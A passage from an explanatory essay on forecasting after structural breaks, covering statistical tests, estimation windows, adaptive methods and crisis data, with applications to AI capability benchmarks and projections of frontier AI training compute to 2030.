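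The resamples always contain the same models, so the interval does not account for the chance that a different set of releases would have given a different slope. As a partial check, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the two newest models. The median doubling time was still 3.0 months, and 82% of resamples still showed a break.

They also scored the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how much computing it used. The largest F was again at 11 December, but it was only 7.2. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 has a p-value of about 0.008. After allowing for the search over dates, the p-value was 0.12, too high to establish a break. BIC would still have favoured two lines by about 4 points, even with the date counted as a parameter. Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

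### Few points after a break

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real break. Power is low when there are few observations after the break, so a nonsignificant result may only mean that it is too early to tell.

Suppose developers release one frontier model every two months, and scores typically fall half a doubling above or below the trend. Twelve models came out before the break, when the doubling time was six months. The table gives the power of a Chow test at the 5% level for someone who knows the date of the break.

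| Models after the break | Doubling time falls to 4 months | Doubling time falls to 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 18% | 59% |
| 10 | 52% | 99% |

With five models, the test misses the smaller change, a rise from two doublings a year to three, more than four times out of five. Someone who also has to search for the date of the break needs a larger F statistic and would usually wait longer to detect the change. The TasteVal search was more likely to detect a change because growth had more than quadrupled and most of the 17 models came after the break.

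Van Norden made a similar calculation for Canadian productivity, which had been growing by 1.4% a year. If growth doubled, the end-of-sample test would have an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters. If growth rose by half, the test would need about five years to have the same chance.

Most later accounts date the pickup in US productivity growth to the mid-1990s. Van Norden cites a review which found that economists' estimates of long-run growth barely moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000. Anyone relying on those estimates used a trend that was too low for several years.

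Altansukh and Osborn point out that false alarms also make forecast errors larger, because a forecaster who wrongly believes in a break discards useful data and so estimates the coefficients less precisely.

In the example with five models after the possible break, a two-year forecast from a line fitted to only those five has a typical error of 2.2 doublings, or a factor of nearly five. If there was no break, a two-year forecast from a line fitted to all 17 models has a typical error of only 0.5 doublings. But if the doubling time really fell to three months, that forecast will be about 3.7 doublings too low, a factor of 13.

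Missing a break is therefore worse than a false alarm in this case. Using only the five latest models gives a lower average squared error than using all of them if the chance of such a break is above about one in three. A forecaster who waits for a p-value below 5% may wait too long, though there are less drastic responses than discarding all the old data.

### How common sudden jumps are

Knowing how often technology trends have jumped in the past helps in judging that chance. The research group AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, including ship size, the speed of transatlantic messages and the power of explosives, for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95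 years.

AI Impacts found ten events that each caused a jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier pace and stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Such jumps appeared in 32% of the trends and made up 1.4% of new data points. On average, they occurred about once per 1,000 years of a trend's history.

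These figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts (2019) drew its cases largely from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden. The group treats its results as a loose upper bound. Neither of the two AI trends it checked, in image recognition and chess, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

Even so, a single significant result is weak evidence of a large jump. If 1.4% of new points are real jumps and a test at the 5% level catches all of them, the test will still raise about 3.5 false alarms for every real jump.

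The survey is much less informative about slope shifts. Ten months at the TasteVal trend's new rate equal almost four years at the old one. That puts the trend about three years ahead of schedule, well short of the survey's ten-year minimum for a moderate jump. Yet a forecaster who kept the old doubling time would be about 2.6 doublings too low after those ten months. Some of the historical jumps came with a lasting change in slope. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new class of materials appeared and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

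Whether a jump exists can also depend on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that grows faster than an exponential.

### A change in the world or in the measurements

A statistical test can detect a change in a series without showing whether the world changed or only the way people measured it. The forecaster should check whether anyone revised the data, changed a definition or added tasks around the date of the break.

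Data revisions can create or remove evidence of a break years later. Van Norden repeated his tests on Canadian productivity using the figures available at each date. Evidence of a break in early 1999 persisted until May 2002, when a major revision of GDP eliminated it. In the 1990s, revisions more often produced evidence of breaks where the original figures had shown none.

When a measure changes, the best check is to apply the old and new versions to the same cases. If METR adds harder tasks and the time horizons of old models rise too, at least part of the jump comes from the change in tasks. If the old models' results stay the same and new models score higher, a real improvement is more likely.

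TasteVal avoids much of this problem because all its models faced the same tasks and used the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the gains depended on having a clear score to aim for. On four of the tasks, they withheld the scoring method from Opus 4.5, released shortly before the break, and Opus 5.0, released after it. Both multipliers fell by roughly half, but the newer model's was still more than nine times the older one's, compared with eight times when the scoring method was provided. These ratios are rough because they come from only four tasks, but they provide no evidence that the clear score explains the newer model's lead.

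The choice of scale may explain part of the break. Extra hours usually bring smaller gains late in a research project, so a slightly better final result can represent many more hours of expert work. If an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 10 hours and needs 30 more to reach 100%, a model that finishes at 90% has a multiplier of 0.25 and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1. Steady gains in quality can appear as accelerating gains in the multiplier.

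The published scores fit this explanation, although those of individual models are uncertain:

| Model | Quality of final result (expert = 1) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

Quality rose 1.6-fold at each step, while the multiplier rose 3.5-fold and then 8-fold. The multiplier's trend also broke at GPT-5.2 when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted it against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time. It doubled every 4.6 points after the break, compared with every 15.7 before it. Faster progress in general capability therefore can't account for the whole break. The effect of the scale and a real improvement in how models design experiments could each account for some of the rest.

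The break still matters for forecasting how much computing AI researchers will save, because the multiplier measures that directly. The evidence so far supports keeping the single trend for forecasting how good their results will be after a fixed 40 hours.

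## Forecasting after a break

After a break, a forecaster has to decide how much old data to keep, how closely to follow the latest values and what to do with data from the crisis itself. Each decision trades bias against noise. Old data pull the forecast towards a mean or growth rate that no longer applies, but a forecast based on only a few new points depends heavily on chance.

### How much old data to keep

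Suppose a series varies randomly around a constant mean, with noise variance s², until the mean shifts by d. The forecaster knows when the shift happened and has m observations from before it and n from after it.

The average of the n new observations is an unbiased estimate of the new mean, with variance s²/n. The average of all n + m observations has a smaller variance, s²/(n + m), but a share m/(n + m) of it comes from the old level, so on average it misses the new mean by dm/(n + m). Pooling the data has the smaller expected squared error if

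[dm/(n + m)]² + s²/(n + m) < s²/n

Moving the second term to the right leaves s²m/[n(n + m)] there. Multiplying both sides by (n + m)²/m² then gives

d² < s²(1/n + 1/m)

The noise in the next value adds s² to the squared error of both forecasts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, divide forecast error into the same parts, which are future noise, bias and estimation error.

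With n = 5 and m = 20, the right-hand side is 0.25s², so the two methods have equal squared error at d = 0.5s. If the shift is 0.25s, pooling has a squared error of 0.08s², half from bias and half from noise, compared with 0.20s² for the new data alone. If the shift is s, pooling has a squared error of 0.68s², well above the 0.20s² for the new data alone.

The quantity s²(1/n + 1/m) is also the variance of the estimated shift, which is the difference between the new and old averages. Pooling is therefore better whenever the true shift is smaller than one standard error of its estimate. A test at the 5% level detects a shift only when the estimate is about two standard errors from zero, so someone who keeps all the old data until a test detects a break will often keep them when they are already making the forecast worse. But the estimate alone is too noisy to determine whether to pool, because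 even with no shift it would be more than one standard error from zero about a third of the time.

The forecaster can also keep only some of the old data. At d = 0.5s, using either all 20 old observations or none gives a squared error of 0.20s², while using only the latest three gives 0.16s². Even at d = s, adding one old observation to the five new ones reduces the error very slightly.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend this reasoning to regression models, which forecast a series from other variables. They show that the best window contains a larger share of old data when the shift is small, when there are few new observations and when the noise increased at the break. In the example with 5 new and 20 old observations, the break-even shift rises from 0.50 to 0.54 standard deviations of the new noise if the old noise was half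 as large, and falls to 0.32 if the old noise was twice as large.

The formula also applies to growth rates if one period's surprise is unrelated to the next period's. Then d is the change in average growth and s is the standard deviation of the period-to-period changes. The break-even point is the same at every forecast horizon, but a mistake adds more error at longer horizons.

In practice, forecasters don't know the size or exact date of the shift. Pesaran and Timmermann consider cross-validation as one option, which holds back the latest stretch of data and picks the estimation window that would have forecast it best. This is little use just after a break, because most of the data from after the break are in the stretch held back. They also recommend a window of at least two or three observations for each parameter, which means four to six points for a straight line.

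### Following the latest values

Forecasting the break itself would avoid the problem. According to Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, this requires a predictable break, relevant information that exists and is available in time, and a model that includes that information and gives usefully accurate results. They could offer no clear-cut economic example of success, so they advise having a robust method ready, one that recovers quickly after an unforeseen break.

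One such method is differencing, or forecasting the change in a series instead of its level. A level shift affects every later value of the series but only one of its changes. The simplest version is the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value. Differencing twice means assuming the latest change will repeat, which gives the forecast 2y − x, where y is the latest value and x the one before it. This also removes an outdated growth rate from the forecast.

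Another method keeps the existing model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the earlier example of a mean that fell from 10 to 6, the forecast made in period 0 for period 1 was 10 and the outcome was 8, an error of −2. Adding this error to the model's forecast of 9 for period 2 gives 7, which is exactly right. Subtracting 2 at each later step of the calculation makes the forecasts further ahead right as well.

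The example works perfectly only because it has no noise. In a stable series with a known mean, forecasting the mean gives an error variance of s². Using the latest value as the forecast adds that value's own noise, which doubles the variance to 2s² and makes the typical error 41% larger. Adding the latest error to a correct model's forecast also doubles the variance. For a series that varies around a stable trend line, differencing twice raises the error variance to 6s².

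If the mean has shifted by d and the forecaster still uses the old mean, the expected squared error is s² + d². The latest value is a better forecast when d is larger than s. Adding the average of the last four errors to the forecast raises the error variance in a stable period by only 25%, but it takes four periods to adjust fully to a level shift. All these corrections carry a temporary shock into the next forecast.

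Exponential weighting lets the forecaster choose how quickly the forecast adapts. After each observation, the estimated mean moves a fraction λ of the way towards the new value, so the weight on each earlier observation shrinks by the same fraction. In a stable series, this weighting adds s²λ/(2 − λ) to the error variance. The table shows the effect of different values of λ.

| λ | Increase in error variance in a stable period | Share of a level shift still missing after 5 periods | After 20 periods |
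|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 1 (latest value only) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model can also become robust by accident. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a simple autoregression to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020 and used it to forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model described the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. They then added seven adjustments for sudden drops and recoveries in 2020. The new model fitted the past closely, with a typical error of 0.2%, but its forecasts were very bad.

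Castle and colleagues explain the simple model's success by its estimate of r, the share of any gap from the mean that survives each period. The unmodelled shifts pushed this estimate towards 1, so the outdated mean had little effect on the model's forecasts and it behaved almost like a random walk. The adjusted model represented the lockdown as a set of changes in the mean, but r may also have changed, so they propose letting r change at each detected break too. Overfitting and an unlucky starting month could also have contributed to the adjusted model's bad forecasts, so this single case is mainly a reason not to judge a model by how well it explains a crisis.

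### A comparison of methods

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, asked whether forecasters should look for breaks or use methods that adapt to them. Their monitoring method adds up a model's one-step errors and signals a break when the total exceeds a critical value that allows for repeated testing. Five periods after a signal, it starts to gradually replace the model fitted to all the data with one fitted only to the new data.

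They compared monitoring with three methods that don't need to detect a break. A rolling window uses only a fixed number of recent observations. They tested a slow version of exponential weighting, with λ = 0.05, and a fast one that averages the forecasts for λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Window averaging makes a forecast from every possible starting date and takes the mean.

In one simulation, the mean of a series shifted after 110 periods, and the researchers scored one-step forecasts from period 100 to 150. The table shows each method's root mean squared error divided by that of a model fitted to all the data, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than that model.

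| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, replacement over 20 periods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Slow exponential weighting | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Fast exponential weighting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Window averaging | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

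Monitoring did not reduce accuracy, but it improved it noticeably only for the largest shift, because it detected breaks late and then needed new data. The short rolling window improved accuracy most when the shift was large, but lost 9% in accuracy when there was no shift. Window averaging was never the most accurate method for the large shifts, but it lost only 1% without a shift.

The researchers then forecast 94 British and 97 American quarterly series one quarter ahead. The next table gives the average relative error. The rolling window and the replacement period used in monitoring are both 40 quarters long.

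| Method | Britain, 2000–08 | United States, 1975–86 | United States, 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Rolling window | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Slow exponential weighting | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Fast exponential weighting | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Window averaging | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

A test on the full sample found breaks in 33 of the 94 British series but only 6 of the 97 American ones. In Britain from 2000 to 2008, window averaging was significantly more accurate than using all the data for 22 series and significantly less accurate for one. In the United States from 1975 to 1986, it was significantly more accurate for none and less accurate for 12. Fast exponential weighting had the largest single failure, an error nearly 16 times the full-data model's on one American series.

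Eklund and colleagues conclude that monitoring for breaks improves forecasts too little to recommend in general, though it suits forecasters who mainly want to avoid very large errors. They prefer window averaging as a general compromise, but no method was best in every case.

The ranking changes if the mean keeps shifting. An earlier paper, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, works out the errors for a series whose mean jumps by a random amount with probability p each period. If T is the length of the series, v is the variance of the jumps and a rolling window contains w observations, the main terms in the expected squared errors are:

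- all the data: Tpv/3
- window averaging: 7Tpv/54
- rolling window: wpv/3

Forecast errors grow with the length of the record when a model uses all the data or window averaging, although window averaging's error is only 39% as large. The rolling window's error stays the same as the record grows, and exponential weighting's error stays bounded. Eklund and colleagues rank exponential weighting first, followed by the rolling window, window averaging and using all the data. They found no clear ranking for one-off breaks.

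In the 2013 simulations, this order held when the mean jumped every ten periods on average, and fast exponential weighting did best. When the mean jumped only every 100 periods, fast exponential weighting was usually the worst of the four adaptive methods. Forecasters choosing how fast to adapt therefore need to estimate how often the series breaks, which they can't do from a short record.

### Averaging across windows and break dates

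Window averaging uses every observation but gives recent ones more weight, because they appear in more of the windows. The next table shows the squared error in estimating the new mean, in units of s², for the earlier example with 20 old observations and 5 new ones. The last column gives the error of the average forecast across all windows of 5 to 25 observations.

| Size of shift | All 25 observations | Latest 5 only | Window averaging |
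|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.25s | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5s | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| s | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2s | 2.60 | 0.20 | 1.44 |

Averaging beats both alternatives at the break-even shift of 0.5s, and it loses little accuracy if nothing has changed. For shifts above about 0.64s, the latest five observations do better if the forecaster knows where the new data begin. After a shift of 2s, averaging is a poor choice because most of the windows still contain old data.

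Pesaran and Pick made similar calculations for a series of 100 observations. Without a break, averaging had a squared error only about 0.01s² higher than a forecast from all the data. When the series shifted by s ten observations before the end, averaging had a squared error about a third of s² lower. Averaging also had a lower squared error than using only the data after an estimated break date for shifts up to 0.75s, by 0.11s² to 0.16s². For a shift of s, using the estimated break date gave better forecasts.

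If a test has found a break but its date is uncertain, the forecaster can average forecasts based on only the plausible dates. Altansukh and Osborn make one forecast for each date in a 95% confidence set, using only the data after that date, and take the mean. All the forecasts use the observations after the last plausible date, some use those between the plausible dates, and none use older ones. A large, obvious break leaves few plausible dates, so the method comes close to using only data from after the break.

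They tested it on US labour productivity growth, with 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2014 to 2018. In manufacturing, average growth fell from 3.6% to 0.2% a year around 2010, and in durable goods from 4.1% to 0.5% around 2011. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a model fitted to all the data.

| Method | Non-farm business | Manufacturing | Durable goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only data after the estimated break | 1.017 | 0.864 | 0.797 |
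| Average over plausible break dates | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.755 |
| Average over all windows | 1.021 | 0.830 | 0.758 |

Averaging over plausible break dates did best in both manufacturing series, where the dates were very uncertain. The confidence sets for the break date contained 25 quarters for manufacturing and 41 for durable goods. In the non-farm business sector, where the full data showed no break in average growth, no method did better than using all the data.

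These results come from a procedure that checks separately whether the noise has changed. Productivity growth in the non-farm business sector became much less variable in 1983, and a procedure without that check produced worse forecasts. With the check, using only the data after the supposed break raised the squared error by 17%, while averaging over plausible break dates raised it by 5%. With only 20 forecasts per series, small differences between the methods could be due to chance, but averaging over plausible dates also usually beat relying on a single estimated date in simulations.

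### What to do with crisis observations

A temporary shock requires a different decision, because the months after it may resemble the months before it more than they resemble the crisis. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, compared several ways of handling such a shock in data on visitors to Australia. They made 12-month forecasts at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022. Australia closed its borders in March 2020, monthly arrivals fell to 2,250 in April, and the borders officially reopened in February 2022.

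Keeping all the data and using a model that adapts quickly worked reasonably well for 2021, when arrivals stayed low. The forecasts for 2022 were nearly flat and missed the recovery. By the end of 2022, an exponential smoothing model, which updates its level, trend and seasonal pattern as described above, had adjusted to the rise, and its forecasts for 2023 were fairly accurate. Such a model largely discards the seasonal pattern from before the crisis, and its forecast ranges are wide.

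Modelling the crisis means adding a variable that is 1 while the borders are closed and 0 otherwise, so that the model can estimate the drop separately from the normal pattern. This gave good forecasts for 2021. For the reopening, the researchers added a steady rise from October 2021. The model greatly overestimated that rise because it had only three months of data to estimate it, so its forecasts for 2022 were particularly poor.

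Dropping the crisis months means treating them as missing. The forecasts for 2020 to 2022 then describe what might have happened without the pandemic, which is useful for measuring its effect but not for planning flights. For 2023, the model included two recent months of data and was much more accurate, though its forecast ranges were too narrow.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar replaced each crisis month with the average for the same month in the three years before the pandemic. This gave similar forecasts to dropping the crisis months. Filling in the months is useful when software can't handle gaps, but the model treats the estimates as real data, so its forecast ranges become even narrower.

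The researchers also made week-ahead forecasts of pedestrian numbers in Melbourne during six lockdowns. A model that followed the latest data took a few weeks to adapt to the first lockdown, but adapted to each of the others within a day or two. Adding a variable for the lockdown dates improved the forecasts slightly, but not around the first lockdown, because many people stayed at home before it began and were slow to return after it ended.

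Averaging the methods worked less well here than averaging across windows. For the Australian forecasts of 2021 and 2022, the average mixed predictions of what would happen with estimates of what would have happened without the pandemic. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar recommend modelling the interruption if its form is simple, and using an adaptive method if the interruption is complex or the future is likely to differ from the past. They suggest dropping the crisis months if only later forecasts matter. They judged the methods largely from graphs of two series, so their advice is based more on experience than on measured accuracy.

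Economists faced the same choice with vector autoregressions, which forecast several series together. In *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) concluded that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating a model's parameters but is inappropriate for forecasting because it may understate uncertainty. The 2020 working paper, *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, said more strongly that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty".

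Suppose monthly shocks normally have a standard deviation of 1, but late in a crisis it is still 5. A model fitted without the crisis months gives a 95% range of about ±2, which will contain the next shock only 30% of the time. Lenza and Primiceri instead let the size of the shocks jump in the pandemic and model how long it stays high. A month with shocks ten times their normal size then gets about a hundredth of the usual weight in estimating the parameters, but the model still allows for large shocks in the months ahead.

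Schorfheide and Song (2024), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler approach of leaving the crisis months out of the estimation. Their model forecast the American economy using 11 monthly and quarterly series. It did poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but its later forecasts were about as good as the median in a survey of professional forecasters. Leaving out a few extreme months can therefore be enough for a good central forecast.

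A forecast still starts from the latest months even if they are left out of the estimation. In the July 2020 version of the study, estimates from data up to the end of 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than estimates that included those months. But the model still started from the collapsed level of activity, and its estimates from past data implied that changes in level last a long time, so it predicted a long-lasting loss of output. A forecaster who expects a quick rebound has to add that judgement separately.

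*Pandemic Priors* offers a compromise between keeping and dropping data from the pandemic months. The method gives each of these months its own adjustment and lets the forecaster set how much of that month's movement the adjustment absorbs. If it absorbs everything, the month has no influence on the other parameters, as in Schorfheide and Song's approach. In the paper's empirical test, the best setting removed most, but not all, of the information from those months.

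### A decision procedure

1. Find out what caused the change, how long the cause is likely to last and whether anyone changed the way the series is measured. This guards against projecting a temporary shock or a new definition years ahead.

2. Estimate the size of the shift and its standard error. If the shift is more than about two standard errors and its date is clear, rely mainly on the new data. If the date is unclear, average over the plausible dates, and if the break itself is doubtful, average across windows. This guards against keeping misleading data, and also against discarding useful data because of a false alarm.

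3. Compare the latest forecasts with the outcomes. If they have missed in the same direction several times, start from the latest level or add the average of the last few errors. This guards against repeating the same miss every period. Using several errors instead of one limits the noise that the correction brings in.

4. Give crisis months little or no weight when estimating normal relationships, but include them when judging how large future shocks might be. This guards against treating a crisis pattern as normal and against ranges that are too narrow.

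5. Test the chosen method from many past starting dates, including some soon after earlier breaks, and compare it with a naive forecast and a model fitted to all the data. This guards against a method that adapts quickly but mostly follows noise.

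## Projecting training compute

Forecasters have been fitting trends to training compute since 2018, so it is possible to score the early ones against later models.

### A 2018 trend extended to 2025

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated how much compute developers used to train well-known AI models. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned to play Go, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Between the two, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing about 11.5-fold a year.

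xAI released its language model Grok 4 in July 2025, 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would by then have doubled 27.4 times and reached 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast is too high by a factor of about 50,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

Poor data explain little of the 4.7 orders of magnitude of error, since OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three. The forecast's slope accounts for about 2.8 orders of magnitude, assuming the true growth rate was five times a year. The other 1.9 come from the starting point, AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the trend that followed. No model used more training compute for almost four years. When a forecast starts from the latest value and that value is an outlier, the resulting error persists throughout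 the forecast.

OpenAI expected growth in training compute to continue in the short term and thought it could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. It warned, however, that no one could tell from past trends how long this one would last, and it did not extend the trend to 2025. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued soon afterwards that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

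A rough calculation using only what people knew in 2018 supports Carey. OpenAI thought that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Suppose the hardware cost $5 million and chip performance per dollar improved by 40% a year. The cost of staying on the trend would then rise about eightfold a year and pass $1 trillion in 2024. A forecaster who made this calculation would have known that the trend had to break before 2025, but not exactly when.

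### Breaks in the trend

Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected data on more models over a longer period and found two breaks. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months. The doubling time fell to about six months when deep learning arrived. In late 2015, a separate group of very large models appeared that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute for this group grew more slowly, doubling every 10.7 months.

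For the largest runs, the second break was therefore an upward level shift followed by slower growth. The jump steepens a single line fitted from 2012 to 2017. Sevilla and colleagues fitted such a line to their own data for those years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. The two analyses give different trends mainly because they group the models differently and cover different years.

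| Period and models | Doubling time | Growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012 | About 2 years | 1.4 times | OpenAI |
| 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | OpenAI |
| 2012–2022, all models | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2015–2022, very large models | 10.7 months | 2.2 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Since 2020, frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5 times | Epoch AI |

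The 2018 trend was much too steep for the years that followed, but the slower 2022 trend for very large models was too shallow. Its fitted line stood at 6 × 10²³ FLOP in February 2022 and reaches 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP when extended to July 2025, about 60 times less than Grok 4 used. The comparison is a little unfair, because the line describes a typical very large model and Grok 4 was the largest. But even the fastest growth in Sevilla and colleagues' range, a doubling every 7.8 months, gives a forecast about 20 times too low.

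The current estimate of growth in training compute is five times a year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Over four years, compute would grow 256 times at the low end of that interval and 1,296 times at the high end.

The estimate also depends on old data. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on them are limited after early 2025. A year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest known run, although a run on the trend would by then have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Larger runs may be secret, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers put much of their compute into testing training recipes before they commit to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly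 better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. A slope shift may therefore have already happened without appearing in the public data.

### Why growth of five times a year cannot last

If the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 5 each year and the total computing capacity of available chips grows by a factor of 2.5, the largest run's share of that capacity doubles every year. At that pace, its share would rise from 1% to 100% in less than seven years.

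Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the 2.5 figure as the yearly growth since 2024 in the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The total stock of chips has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. It roughly tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, ignoring chips that owners retire. The largest run's share then has to rise 1.9-fold in 2026 and nearly double each year after that. The simple calculation is therefore slightly too pessimistic for now but will soon be about right.

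Grok 4's share was small. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the world had AI chips equivalent to 16 million of Nvidia's H100s in operation at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the stock in mid-2025 was about 9 million, and the chips reached 40% of their top speed in practice, a year of the world's capacity came to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4 used 0.4% of that. (The run that the 2018 trend predicted would have occupied the whole end-2025 stock for about 130 years.)

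Funding is likely to limit training compute long before chip supply does. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, while training costs grow by a factor of 3.5. These figures are consistent with training compute growing fivefold each year, since 5 divided by 1.49 is 3.4.

### What has filled the gap so far

Longer training runs account for part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so the computing power in use at any moment has needed to grow by a factor of only 3.6 a year. Runs will probably stop getting longer soon. A run longer than about nine months is a poor investment, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. On the current trend, runs will reach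 that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

The leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, compared with threefold for the world in 2025. Combined with longer runs, that allows training compute to grow by a factor of 4 × 1.4, or 5.6, a year. Such a company could have kept up with the fivefold trend without devoting a larger share of its chips to its biggest run.

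Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI, so OpenAI had room to shift some of it to training. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought such shifts could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years even if investment in chips slowed.

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, and their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three. Once the leading companies can't increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

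Accelerating growth in the world's computing capacity instead would be extremely expensive. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. For capacity to quadruple each year while chips improve by a factor of 1.49, investment would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

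Construction times could also slow growth. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing its returns. Growth then slows if investors wait for those returns before funding the next increase. Extending OpenAI's growth at the time gave a trillion-dollar stock of computing hardware around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for the delays.

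That estimate started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The argument about construction times may still be right, but there was no slowdown in its first year.

However, the supply of compute shows signs of strain. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. When a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, it has fewer left for training.

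### A projection to 2030

These limits make it possible to predict a slope shift before it happens, which is rarely possible with economic series. The table starts from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, the value that fivefold growth from Grok 4 implies. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s and could complete a training run of that size in about 100 days. The last column assumes that additions to the world's capacity keep growing 2.5 times a year.

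| Growth of the largest run | Largest run in December 2030 | Share of a year's world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year throughout | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 14% |
| 5 times until the end of 2028, then 2.5 | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3.5% |
| 2.5 times from the start of 2027 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 0.9% |

The first row requires one company to put a seventh of the world's AI capacity into a single model for a year, which seems unlikely. The middle row is the best guess, because the leading companies' shares of the chip supply could keep rising until about the end of 2028. It is also close to an older Epoch AI estimate that chip production in 2030 could support a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP (range 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰).

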